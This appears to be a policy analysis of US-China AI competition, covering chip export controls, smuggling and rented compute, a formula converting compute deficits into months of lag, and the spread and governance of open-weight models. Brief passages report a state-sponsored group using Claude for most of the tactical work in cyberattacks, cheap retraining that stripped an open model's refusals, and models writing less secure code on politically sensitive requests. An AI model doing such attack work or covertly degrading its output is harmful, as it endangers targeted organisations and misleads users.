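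China makes only a small share of the AI chips it needs. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips will have the power of 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output will be less than 4% of Nvidia's. David Feith cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which puts Huawei's output at 1% to 2% of America's.

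Memory is the main bottleneck for Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that about half of Huawei's 2026 chips use a slower kind of memory, a third depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and only about 240,000 use Chinese-made HBM. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Controls on chipmaking machines also keep Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, from packing transistors as densely as Nvidia's manufacturer does. On these figures, the controls on tools and memory have worked better than the controls on finished chips.

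Smugglers have supplied much of the rest. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its researchers made one estimate from indictments and news reports about chips leaving legal supply chains, with a median of about 530,000. They made another from the number of dealers in China and the quantities they sell, with a median of about 700,000.

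Publicly alleged smuggling cases involve almost 300,000 chips in total. In the largest, prosecutors accuse staff of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that was sending them on to China. The main uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected, and Epoch AI allows for a detection rate anywhere from 10% to 80%. CNAS and ChinaTalk give estimates of similar size, but the three are not fully independent, because Epoch AI took much of its dealer model from CNAS and ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure. Trade statistics provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Dealers have little reason to hide the goods once they reach China, where selling them is legal.

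Chinese companies can also rent the chips they are not allowed to buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as America tightened its controls on China. UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips* reports an October 2026 estimate by the Institute for Progress that overseas data centres would supply about 24% of China's computing power by the end of 2026 and 31% by the end of 2027.

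For years Washington did little to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips remotely. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested that this might have been strategic, because renting let the American government observe Chinese companies, preserved business for American cloud providers and left Washington able to threaten to cut off access. BIS now says its 2023 rule already prohibited much of this renting. But, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips And Formally Rescinds* (2026) points out, BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its rules, and had supported a bill to give it authority over the practice. The bill has passed only the House, so the new rule may face a legal challenge.

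### What a deficit is worth in months

A shortage of chips can be converted into a lag. Suppose the computing power in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year and China always has a tenth as much as America. The lag is the time America took to grow tenfold:

**lag in years = log(deficit) ÷ log(yearly growth)**

With these numbers the lag is 1.4 years, or 17 months. Tenfold is a round figure but a reasonable one, because the national shares differ by a factor of seven, the two data centres differ by a factor of 14, and Anthropic outspent MiniMax and Zhipu combined by more than ten to one.

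The 17-month lag would apply only if methods never improved. If better methods also make each chip three times as useful every year, as Aschenbrenner estimates, and both countries get them at the same time, America's effective computing power grows fifteenfold a year. The lag then falls to 10 months, because China can match an old American model by using this year's methods on its smaller stock of chips.

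| China's computing power | Lag if methods stand still | Lag if both sides' methods improve threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of America's | 17 months | 10 months |
| The same, minus rented chips (24%) | 19 months | 11 months |
| The same, minus smuggled chips (one third) | 20 months | 12 months |

Ending all the smuggling would add two or three months to America's lead, and ending all the renting would add one or two. These estimates assume that a laboratory that loses a third of its chips has to shrink its largest training run by a third. It could instead keep that run at full size and cut back on serving customers or on smaller experiments, which would reduce the delay at first.

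The formula also allows a rough comparison of chips with secrets. If Chinese laboratories got every new method a year late, their 10-month lag would grow to about 15 months. A tenfold shortage of chips would therefore cause about twice as much lag as a one-year delay in getting methods, which favours Amodei's ranking over Aschenbrenner's. This result depends on Aschenbrenner's own estimate of how fast methods improve, and if they improved faster, keeping them secret would matter more.

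A given deficit in computing power means a longer delay when computing power grows more slowly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If training runs grew at that rate instead of fivefold, a tenfold deficit would mean a delay of 12 months with shared methods, or 23 months if methods stood still.

### Why the measured lag is shorter still

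Most measurements put Chinese models four to eight months behind American ones, not ten or seventeen. If both countries use the same methods, an eight-month lag corresponds to a sixfold deficit in effective computing power, and a four-month lag to about a two-and-a-half-fold one. Unless the tests overstate Chinese models' abilities or the deficit is smaller than tenfold, each Chinese chip must be 1.6 to 4 times as productive as the tenfold figure implies.

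Chinese developers may be more efficient. In written testimony to the House select committee on China, Kyle Chan named limited access to computing power and capital as one reason the Chinese industry concentrates on efficiency. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* describes some of the adaptations, such as answering many users' requests in one large batch. DeepSeek used H800 chips for its V3 and R1 models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 achieved an elevenfold saving over GPT-5. Half a year of ordinary progress in methods explains a factor of only 1.7 of that saving, which leaves a factor of more than six unexplained.

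But efficiency narrows the gap only until American laboratories match it, and DeepSeek published its methods. Efficiency could explain a lag shorter than ten months only if China had methods that American laboratories lack or have not bothered to use.

The ten-month figure already accounts for published research, since it assumes that both countries get every method at once. There is good evidence that openly available know-how can save a great deal of computing. Stanford HAI notes that OLMo 3.1 Think, an American open model, matched xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, solely through careful selection of its training data. But those tests measure only part of a model's ability, and the leading American laboratories publish little, so nobody can say how much of their know-how reaches China through published research.

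Distillation alone could account for the whole difference. Epoch AI guessed, with low confidence, that it makes a tenfold disadvantage several times smaller, and the unexplained difference is at most a factor of four. Smuggled and rented chips could also account for part of it if the tenfold estimate leaves them out.

### Did the controls push Chinese developers towards openness?

Chinese developers also rely on one another's published work, and the controls may have encouraged this. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) counted forks on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A fork is a copy of a project that a programmer makes in their own account to use or change.

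Jin and colleagues looked at the weeks around four American policy events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, the export controls of October 2022, their revision in October 2023, and the December 2024 rule. Forks of projects related to language models rose by 0.143 per project per week among developers they associated with China, and by 0.012 among those they associated with the United States. The difference was largest around the events that directly restricted advanced chips. The researchers think developers who were less sure of access to foreign technology turned to models they could run and alter themselves.

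The researchers are right to describe this as an association, because they did not know where the developers were and guessed from the time of day. They assigned forks made in hours 0 to 17 to China and later ones to the United States. If the clock is Coordinated Universal Time, which GitHub uses, the "Chinese" hours include the whole European working day and the American morning. They also cover 18 hours of the day, compared with six for the United States, so a worldwide rise in interest would produce a larger increase in the Chinese series. The comparison with projects unrelated to language models does not fully solve this problem, since a worldwide rise might affect only language models.

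Other news could also have caused the increase. DeepSeek published V3 on 26 December 2024, less than four weeks after the fourth event, and many programmers would have copied related projects whatever BIS had done. Four events are too few for such coincidences to average out, and one of them, the CHIPS Act, mainly subsidised American chipmaking.

Jin and colleagues also found that after October 2022 Chinese researchers published more papers on saving computing power, relative to American researchers. They compared the number of papers, not their share of each country's AI research, so general growth in Chinese AI research would also have raised the figure. China's government was already promoting open-source software in its five-year plan for 2021 to 2025, before the main chip controls, so the controls may have made an existing policy more attractive.

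### Two readings of the same record

Critics of the controls can point out that Chinese laboratories are only months behind after four years of restrictions. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, at least on paper, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. That happened partly because American rules had interrupted Nvidia's sales. If the controls also led Chinese developers to use computing power more efficiently, they may have strengthened the industry they were meant to hold back.

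Supporters answer that without the controls the gap would have been smaller, or China would be ahead. They have some direct evidence that the chip shortage hurts. SemiAnalysis reports that DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips delayed the training of its next model, and that DeepSeek still used Western hardware to generate most of its answers to users. Smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Nobody would pay that if Huawei's chips were nearly as good or if efficiency had made chips unimportant. A laboratory that pays double gets half as many chips for its money, which, by the formula, adds three to five months of lag.

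This evidence shows that the controls hinder rival developers, but not how large the gap would have been without them. It is also uncertain whether the gap has narrowed, because the measured trend depends on which test is used.

Comparing Chinese laboratories with similar staff and budgets but different access to chips would help show how much the controls contribute to America's lead. If laboratories with smuggled or rented Nvidia chips were consistently several months ahead of those using Huawei's, the controls would deserve much of the credit, and less if the two groups were level. The comparison needs records of which chips each laboratory used to train its models, but companies that rely on smuggled chips are unlikely to publish them.

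Changes in the supply of chips will also test the controls. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign memory in 2026. If the controls work, the lag should grow in 2027 and 2028, unless sales of H200 chips make up for the loss. The remote-access rule gives foreign data centres that already serve Chinese companies 90 days to get a licence, so China could lose access to a quarter of its computing power within a few months.

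The result might still be hard to detect. Losing all the rented chips should add only one or two months to the lag, and Epoch AI's two methods already give estimates two months apart for the same models in 2026. America has also been loosening one control while tightening another, and the effects could cancel out.

### Controls on the models themselves

The government has tried to control models as well as chips. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Exporters would have needed a licence for every destination unless an exception applied. BIS planned to approve licences for 18 allies and partners and normally refuse them for other destinations (Wiley Rein, *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI And Controls On Advanced Computing*, 2025).

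The rule exempted published weights. A company would have needed permission to store its best closed model on a server in Brazil, but not to post the same model online for everyone, including the Chinese government. Licensing was impractical for published weights because it relies on the exporter knowing who the customer is, and a publisher has no particular customer for officials to vet. To cover published weights, the government would have had to restrict publication itself.

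In May 2025, before most of the rule's requirements took effect, BIS announced that it would not enforce it. BIS also said it planned to rescind the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance Regarding Advanced* (2025), but did not formally do so until the remote-access rule of November 2026. So there is no record of how well the rule would have worked. Its licensing requirements were aimed at exports by a model's owner or customers, and would have done little to stop spies or laboratories distilling the model's answers.

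In June 2026 the Commerce Department went much further with a single company. It sent Anthropic letters requiring it to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity* that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. The government partly reversed itself the same month. The department had authorised release to "specific trusted partners", according to the title of a bulletin by the law firm Mayer Brown that Woodward and Rogoyski cite.

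The effect of this on China is hard to judge. Anthropic already did not sell Claude there, but turning the models off would have stopped any laboratories from distilling them through resellers while they were off. A company that cannot quickly tell foreigners from Americans will also struggle to tell a disguised Chinese laboratory from an ordinary customer, so a licence requirement alone would not keep such laboratories out once the models were back on sale.

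The harm to allies is clearer. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that governments should protect themselves against sudden loss of access, partly by keeping open-weight models available. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so a control meant to protect America's lead in time could push allies towards them and reduce America's lasting benefits from being first. No government can cut off access to published weights in the same way, so although China is planning its own limits on model exports, it could not recall the models its companies have already published.

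### Running a published model takes few chips

Chip controls work mainly by making training expensive. Someone who downloads a trained model avoids that expense and needs only enough chips to run it.

Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.4 terabytes. Huawei's Ascend 950PR has 128 gigabytes of memory, so 11 of these chips could hold the model. Doubling that to leave room for computation gives 22 chips per copy. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 750,000 950PRs in 2026, enough for about 34,000 copies. The copies would be slow, because the 950PR is better at processing a request than at generating the answer, but a government could run them without buying any American chips.

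It could also rent American chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so on the same assumptions a copy needs about 36 H100s. The November rule applies above the equivalent of about 750 H100s, so a foreign data centre could run about 20 copies without needing a licence under that provision.

Twenty copies would be too few to serve the Chinese public, but they could do a lot of hacking, because a campaign against a few dozen organisations does not need a national supply of chips. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that one full attempt at a simulated attack on a company's network cost about £65 in early 2026. They also describe a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude against roughly 30 organisations in 2025, with the model doing an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

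Other uses need far more chips. A government that wanted AI to do much of its scientific research, or to develop the next generation of models, would need chips to run very large numbers of copies and the experiments they design. A tenfold shortage still matters for these uses, and Amodei's argument holds even for a model that anyone can download. If an American laboratory published its best model, China could immediately use it for any task that a few hundred chips can handle, but the chip controls would still limit larger uses.

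## What open release has done for those who publish and those who download

Meta's Llama models were the best-known open-weight models from 2023 until early 2025, when Chinese companies' models took their place. Records now exist of what happened after an American company published its models and after Chinese companies did.

### Llama in China

In November 2024 Reuters reported that six Chinese researchers had turned an early version of Meta's Llama model into a military tool called ChatBIT. Some of them worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of China's armed forces. They wanted ChatBIT to process intelligence and help officers make operational decisions. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce the ban against people who already had the model.

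China's armed forces probably gained little from Llama. The model that the researchers used had only 13 billion parameters and was far from the frontier. They retrained it on about 100,000 records of military dialogue, a tiny amount, and didn't say whether the army was using the result. By the time Reuters found their paper, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published better models, so the army could have managed without Llama.

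Chinese companies may have gained more. In November 2023 the start-up 01.AI released a model with the same architecture (the arrangement of its parts) as Llama, though 01.AI had trained the weights itself. DeepSeek's first large language model, described in a technical report from January 2024, also mostly follows Llama's design. Copying the design saved these companies some work, and software written for Llama could run their models with few changes, much as IBM's programs ran on Soviet Ryad computers. But the companies still had to collect the data and pay for the training.

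Nobody has estimated how many months Llama's release saved the developers who downloaded it. Meta gave away few design secrets, because Llama combined ideas that others had already published. Researchers at a Chinese company published one of those ideas, a method for tracking word order, in 2021.

### What Meta got back

Meta announced in March 2025 that people had downloaded Llama models a billion times. American start-ups and universities got a capable model they could alter and run themselves. Outside programmers wrote software for Llama, including llama.cpp, which runs language models on ordinary laptops. But llama.cpp also runs Alibaba's Qwen models, so some of the work that Llama attracted now helps Meta's Chinese rivals.

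Meta's share of users has fallen. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million scientific papers for language models used in the research. Among papers that used models from several families, the share using Llama fell from 58.7% in 2024 to 41.3% in the first half of 2026. Qwen's share in 2026 was 62.1%. Qwen has also overtaken Llama in total downloads, according to The News' *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead*.

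Llama never led the frontier, since Meta took more than a year to match GPT-4 on one test. Meta benefited from Llama being the default free model, but that advantage faded once someone else offered a better free one.

### States that cannot train a frontier model

Russia, Iran and North Korea have no laboratory near the frontier, so a downloaded model can give them something they could not build. Suppose such a state would take five years on average to get a substitute by other means, a rate of 0.2 a year. By Commey's formula, it would have an 82% chance of still lacking one after a year, compared with 39% for the adversary in Commey's example. Publishing a model equally useful to both would therefore benefit the weaker state about twice as much.

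These governments' hackers already use whatever models they can get. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft reported that hackers linked to Russia, Iran, North Korea and China had used OpenAI's closed models, mostly for tasks such as research, translation and help with code. OpenAI closed their accounts. The publisher of an open-weight model cannot cut off people who have downloaded it, and the model's built-in safeguards are cheap to remove. Citing the House committees' investigation of Chinese models, Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that retraining cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest open model from about 95% to between 3% and 6%, for an estimated $4,400.

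Besides a model, a hostile state needs skilled people, computers and a reason to attack. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Graham Webster, a Stanford scholar of Chinese technology policy, is unsure whether any attackers have all of these and lack only a better model. Some attackers do find open models useful. In October 2026, the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*).

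Russia, Iran and North Korea can download Chinese models whatever America does, so an American release adds less harm than it would if those models were unavailable. Suppose one of these states would take five years on average to develop its own substitute for an American model, while Chinese developers publish an adequate one after six months on average. If both arrive at constant rates, access to the Chinese models cuts the state's chance of still lacking a substitute after a year from 82% to 11%. If Chinese developers stopped publishing, keeping American models closed would deny these states much more than it does now.

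### How far Chinese models have spread

Some of the most quoted figures come from OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers send requests to many companies' models. AI Central's *The Undercut* cites figures that CNBC published in July 2026. Chinese models' share of the service's tokens had been 4.5% a year earlier. It was above 30% every week from early February and peaked at 46% in June. Later in July, AP (2026) reported that the five most popular models on OpenRouter over the previous month were all Chinese.

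*The Undercut* presents a figure from OpenRouter as nearly half of American companies' AI traffic, which is a large overstatement. OpenRouter attracts people who compare prices and switch between models, while a company that only wants Claude can buy it directly from Anthropic. More than half of OpenRouter's traffic is programming, so the figure is weaker evidence about other uses.

The shares are also of tokens, not revenue. DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost $0.14 per million input tokens and GPT-5.5 cost $5.00. If all tokens from Chinese models had cost the lower price and all others the higher one, the Chinese models' 46% of tokens would have brought in about 2% of the revenue. Real prices vary more, so their true share of revenue was probably higher than 2% but probably still far below 46%.

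Downloads are another imperfect measure, because someone may download a model and never use it, or download it once and run it for millions of customers. Bot Mutiny reports that the House committees found Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading online library of open models over the preceding year.

Dunivin's study comes closer to measuring real use, at least in science. It separates papers that used a single family of models from those that used several, because researchers who compare many models have not chosen one. In the first half of 2026, 44% of the single-family papers used an open-weight family, and 60.5% of those used a Chinese one, so Chinese open models accounted for about 27% of all single-family papers. Software was used to identify which papers had used a model and not just mentioned it, and it classified about 89% of test passages correctly.

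The 60.5% figure owes a lot to scientists in China. After adjusting for other differences between the papers, Dunivin estimates the following shares for 2026:

| Authors | Used a Chinese open-weight model | Used another open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| At Chinese institutions | 37.1% | 15.0% |
| No observed link to China | 9.2% | 18.5% |

Scientists without a link to China chose other countries' open models twice as often as Chinese ones. Scientists in China have another reason to choose Qwen, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models there. So the study is good evidence that Chinese developers have won over researchers at home, but only modest evidence that they have done so elsewhere.

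The benefits of being first may not last. OpenAI's GPT models appeared in 80.9% of single-family papers in 2023, which Dunivin attributes to first-mover advantage, but their share had fallen to 44.2% by 2026.

### Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor

The House committees' November 2026 report gives a closer view of how three American companies use Chinese models. Constantin (2026), in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*, summarises the details:

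- Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on American servers. One handles about 80,000 conversations with guests and hosts a day, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls.
- DoorDash, the food delivery company, has put 25 Chinese model families to real use, which it defined as spending at least $5,000 on running each one.
- Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model, Composer 2, by training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 further on code.

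The committees found that the companies were adopting the models because they were cheap, customisable and close to the frontier in performance, and that America had no open-weight alternative as good for the price. According to Bot Mutiny, the best American open-weight model came tenth in an independent ranking that the committees consulted, behind six Chinese ones.

China's immediate gain from these three companies is rather small. Bot Mutiny reports that Airbnb and DoorDash had paid nothing to a Chinese developer. When a company runs a downloaded model on American servers, the developer need not receive any data about how people use it. Cursor put its improvements into its own product, and the public learned which model it had built on only because an outside developer identified it. Moonshot gained publicity from this, while Cursor got a strong model to build on without having to train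 it from scratch.

Other users do publish what they build. In June 2026, just after the American government had restricted access to Anthropic's models, Rio de Janeiro's city government released an open model based on Alibaba's Qwen, according to Lawfare. Alibaba can learn from that model. So open release brings outside improvements back to the publisher, as Zuckerberg said it would, but only when the people who make them choose to share them.

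Webster describes some less direct benefits. DeepSeek's fame showed Chinese start-ups that publishing a strong model helps them attract investors and staff. People who build on Qwen may later buy services from Alibaba's cloud business. Open release also helps a company that is short of chips, because outsiders run the model for many of its users on their own chips, which leaves the company more of its chips for training.

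Chinese developers have also started to ask for money. Webster notes that Moonshot and then Alibaba sought a share of the revenue that outside hosts earn from their models. The more they charge, the more their models resemble the closed ones they compete with.

### Can the users leave?

The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China fear that American companies will come to depend on Chinese models. They compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees' report quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Lawfare makes the same comparison and describes how Ethiopia needed years and a second Chinese supplier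 to regain bargaining power over its own network.

A language model is easier to replace than a mobile network. Much software just sends the model text and gets text back, so a company can often switch by sending the same text to another model. DoorDash told the committees that it could replace Chinese models in most of its uses almost at once, although replacing one built into a larger system could take up to six months. The automation company Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, and it could probably leave DeepSeek just as easily.

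DoorDash's statement is imperfect evidence, because the company was answering a congressional investigation into its reliance on China and had good reason to make that reliance sound slight. It also employs many skilled engineers, so a hospital or a city government that had paid a contractor to adapt Qwen might find switching slower and more expensive. Even so, six months for the hardest case is short compared with the years it takes to replace a telephone network.

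Anysphere told the committees that it planned to explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", but it has made no decision and given no timetable. The motive may be commercial as well as political, since SpaceX, which bought Anysphere in August 2026, develops its own Grok models with Cursor's help. But if a company can consider replacing the model underneath its flagship product, that model's developer has little leverage over it.

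The committees' warning about tracing is more convincing. Someone can download a model, alter it, rename it and build it into another product without telling the buyer where it came from. A buyer who does not know that a product contains a Chinese model cannot decide to replace it. This matters for security. Bot Mutiny reports that the committees cited research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. But hidden use gives the model's developer little commercial power, because a supplier cannot easily raise prices for buyers who do not know they are using its model.

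### A lead or a strong second place

DoorDash uses a Chinese model for work where price matters most and an Anthropic model where ability does, much as one would expect if openness had won China a strong second place. Its automated code reviewer gives simpler work to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and harder work to Anthropic's Fable 5, according to ComplexDiscovery's *DoorDash AI Inquiry Turns Model Selection Into a Governance Test*. In the company's own tests, this pair did better and cost less than the two Anthropic models it had been using.

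Chinese models have occasionally ranked first on individual tests. Kimi K3 displaced Fable 5 at the top of a popular ranking for building the visible part of websites within a day of its release in July 2026, the first Chinese model to do so, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). On broader measures, the best open Chinese models were still months behind. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that leading Chinese AI founders thought the shortage of computing power left China about two years behind, a larger gap than the test results support.

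The USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, is more optimistic about what openness does for Chinese developers. Reuters' *China's Open-Source AI Dominates Global Downloads, Threatens US Leadership* (2026) quotes its argument that the spread of open Chinese models creates a "self-reinforcing competitive advantage" despite the chip controls. That is plausible where users send back improvements or become paying customers, but less so for companies like Airbnb, which run the model elsewhere and pay the developer nothing.

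It is also hard to know how much openness helped Chinese developers catch up. Distillation, smuggled chips, more efficient methods and one another's published work could all have contributed. China's strong second place may also be a reason for its openness as much as a result of it, because developers who are behind have more reason to publish in the race that Mladenovic and colleagues modelled. Neither Meta nor the Chinese companies have led the frontier while publishing their best models, so their record cannot show whether an open developer could stay in front.

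### Beijing's second thoughts

Chinese officials began private talks in June 2026 about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* (2026). The Commerce Ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, and CNAS notes that the options went as far as barring public release. On 17 July, soon after news of the meetings came out, President Xi Jinping gave a speech encouraging open source and also calling for laws and emergency systems to keep AI secure. In August, Cheung and Wang described the likely compromise, in which developers could release basic models freely, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China.

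On 16 October the ministries of commerce and science published draft export controls covering 23 AI technologies. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a company would need a licence to export the weights and other core technology of a model that met any one of these tests:

| Test in the draft | Chinese models that met it in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ operations in training | none; the largest used about a fifth of that |
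| At least 2 trillion parameters | four, including Kimi K3 |
| Among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, use or safety | depends on the ranking |

The third test could cover a great many models, because the draft does not name a ranking and a high place on one narrow measure might be enough. But The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the size and ranking tests as applying to models trained on "important data", a category that China's internet regulator defines by the damage a leak could do. That would make the rule narrower. On 20 November, five days after the public comment period ended, the law firm Akin wrote in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) that the scope was still unsettled.

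The draft may restrict open models only mildly. It would exempt technology that is already public, and a ministry spokesperson promised automatic licences for open-source development, so companies could export once they had registered the exports (Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*). The registration requirement took effect immediately. Within about a week, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained permission for open-source release and overseas licensing (*DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, 2026).

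Developers have still become more cautious. Ding and Anderson reported in November that Alibaba had unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Tencent and Moonshot had reduced their newest models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, which other parts of the draft also target. Alibaba's decision may have little to do with the government. It had already kept the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 closed earlier in the year. Webster thinks this was probably because Alibaba has a large cloud business and can earn money by serving the model itself. It went back to publishing weights with Qwen 3.8.

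The ministry says it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, and does not mention preserving a lead. Safety and preserving a lead would both become stronger motives as China approached the frontier. Webster reports that Chinese experts argue that a country six months behind can watch what goes wrong in America and stop its own companies from publishing a similar model. A country that caught up would lose that warning and have more to give away. ChinaTalk points out that in recent years the catalogue of controlled technologies has mostly listed ones in which China dominates world production, such as rare-earth processing.

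China would still have reasons to keep publishing. Its companies lack the chips to serve the whole world, and open models win them goodwill and attention they might not otherwise get. It could do what Meta does, keeping the newest models closed and publishing older or smaller ones. The clearest test would come if a Chinese developer applied to publish the world's best model. If Beijing approved it automatically, a state could evidently take the lead and stay open. A refusal would suggest that openness was mainly a way to catch up.

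### Bans, disclosure and an American alternative

Some American officials want to restrict the use of Chinese models. An order made public in October 2026 banned DeepSeek from the systems of federal civilian agencies, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. The House committees would extend the ban to all Chinese-developed models in federal systems and federal contract work, with a narrow process for exceptions, and to high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. Reuters' *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk* reports that the Trump administration is also considering a rule that would make companies publicly disclose their use of Chinese models. The rule is meant to discourage such use without a new ban that might anger industry or Beijing.

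In July 2026, companies urged the White House not to restrict Chinese open models, and their case is reasonable for private use. A general ban would raise American companies' costs and would be hard to enforce, because a renamed model shows little trace of its origin. It would not slow research in Chinese laboratories, so it would do little for America's lead in time. It might win back some customers in America, but companies in Brazil or Indonesia could keep using Qwen.

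The committees' report also proposes a national open-weight initiative to help America compete. It would offer developers public computing power, shared testing facilities and "lawful access" to American frontier models for training. The last sounds like authorised distillation, so American open models would improve partly by the method Chinese laboratories are accused of using without permission. On a smaller scale, the National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised the Allen Institute for AI $152 million in August 2025 to build open models for science.

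An American developer could publish an open model without giving away much of the country's lead. If the model were about as good as Kimi K3, the Chinese government would gain very little, because it already has Kimi K3. Most of the benefit would go to companies and allied governments that want to run a model themselves and would prefer one that is not Chinese.

An American initiative to release free models would need continued funding, however. Anthropic and OpenAI would lose some customers to a good free model, so they have little reason to build one. Llama's decline suggests that programmers leave a free model soon after a better one appears, so the initiative would need to match the best Chinese releases every few months for as long as Chinese companies keep publishing them.
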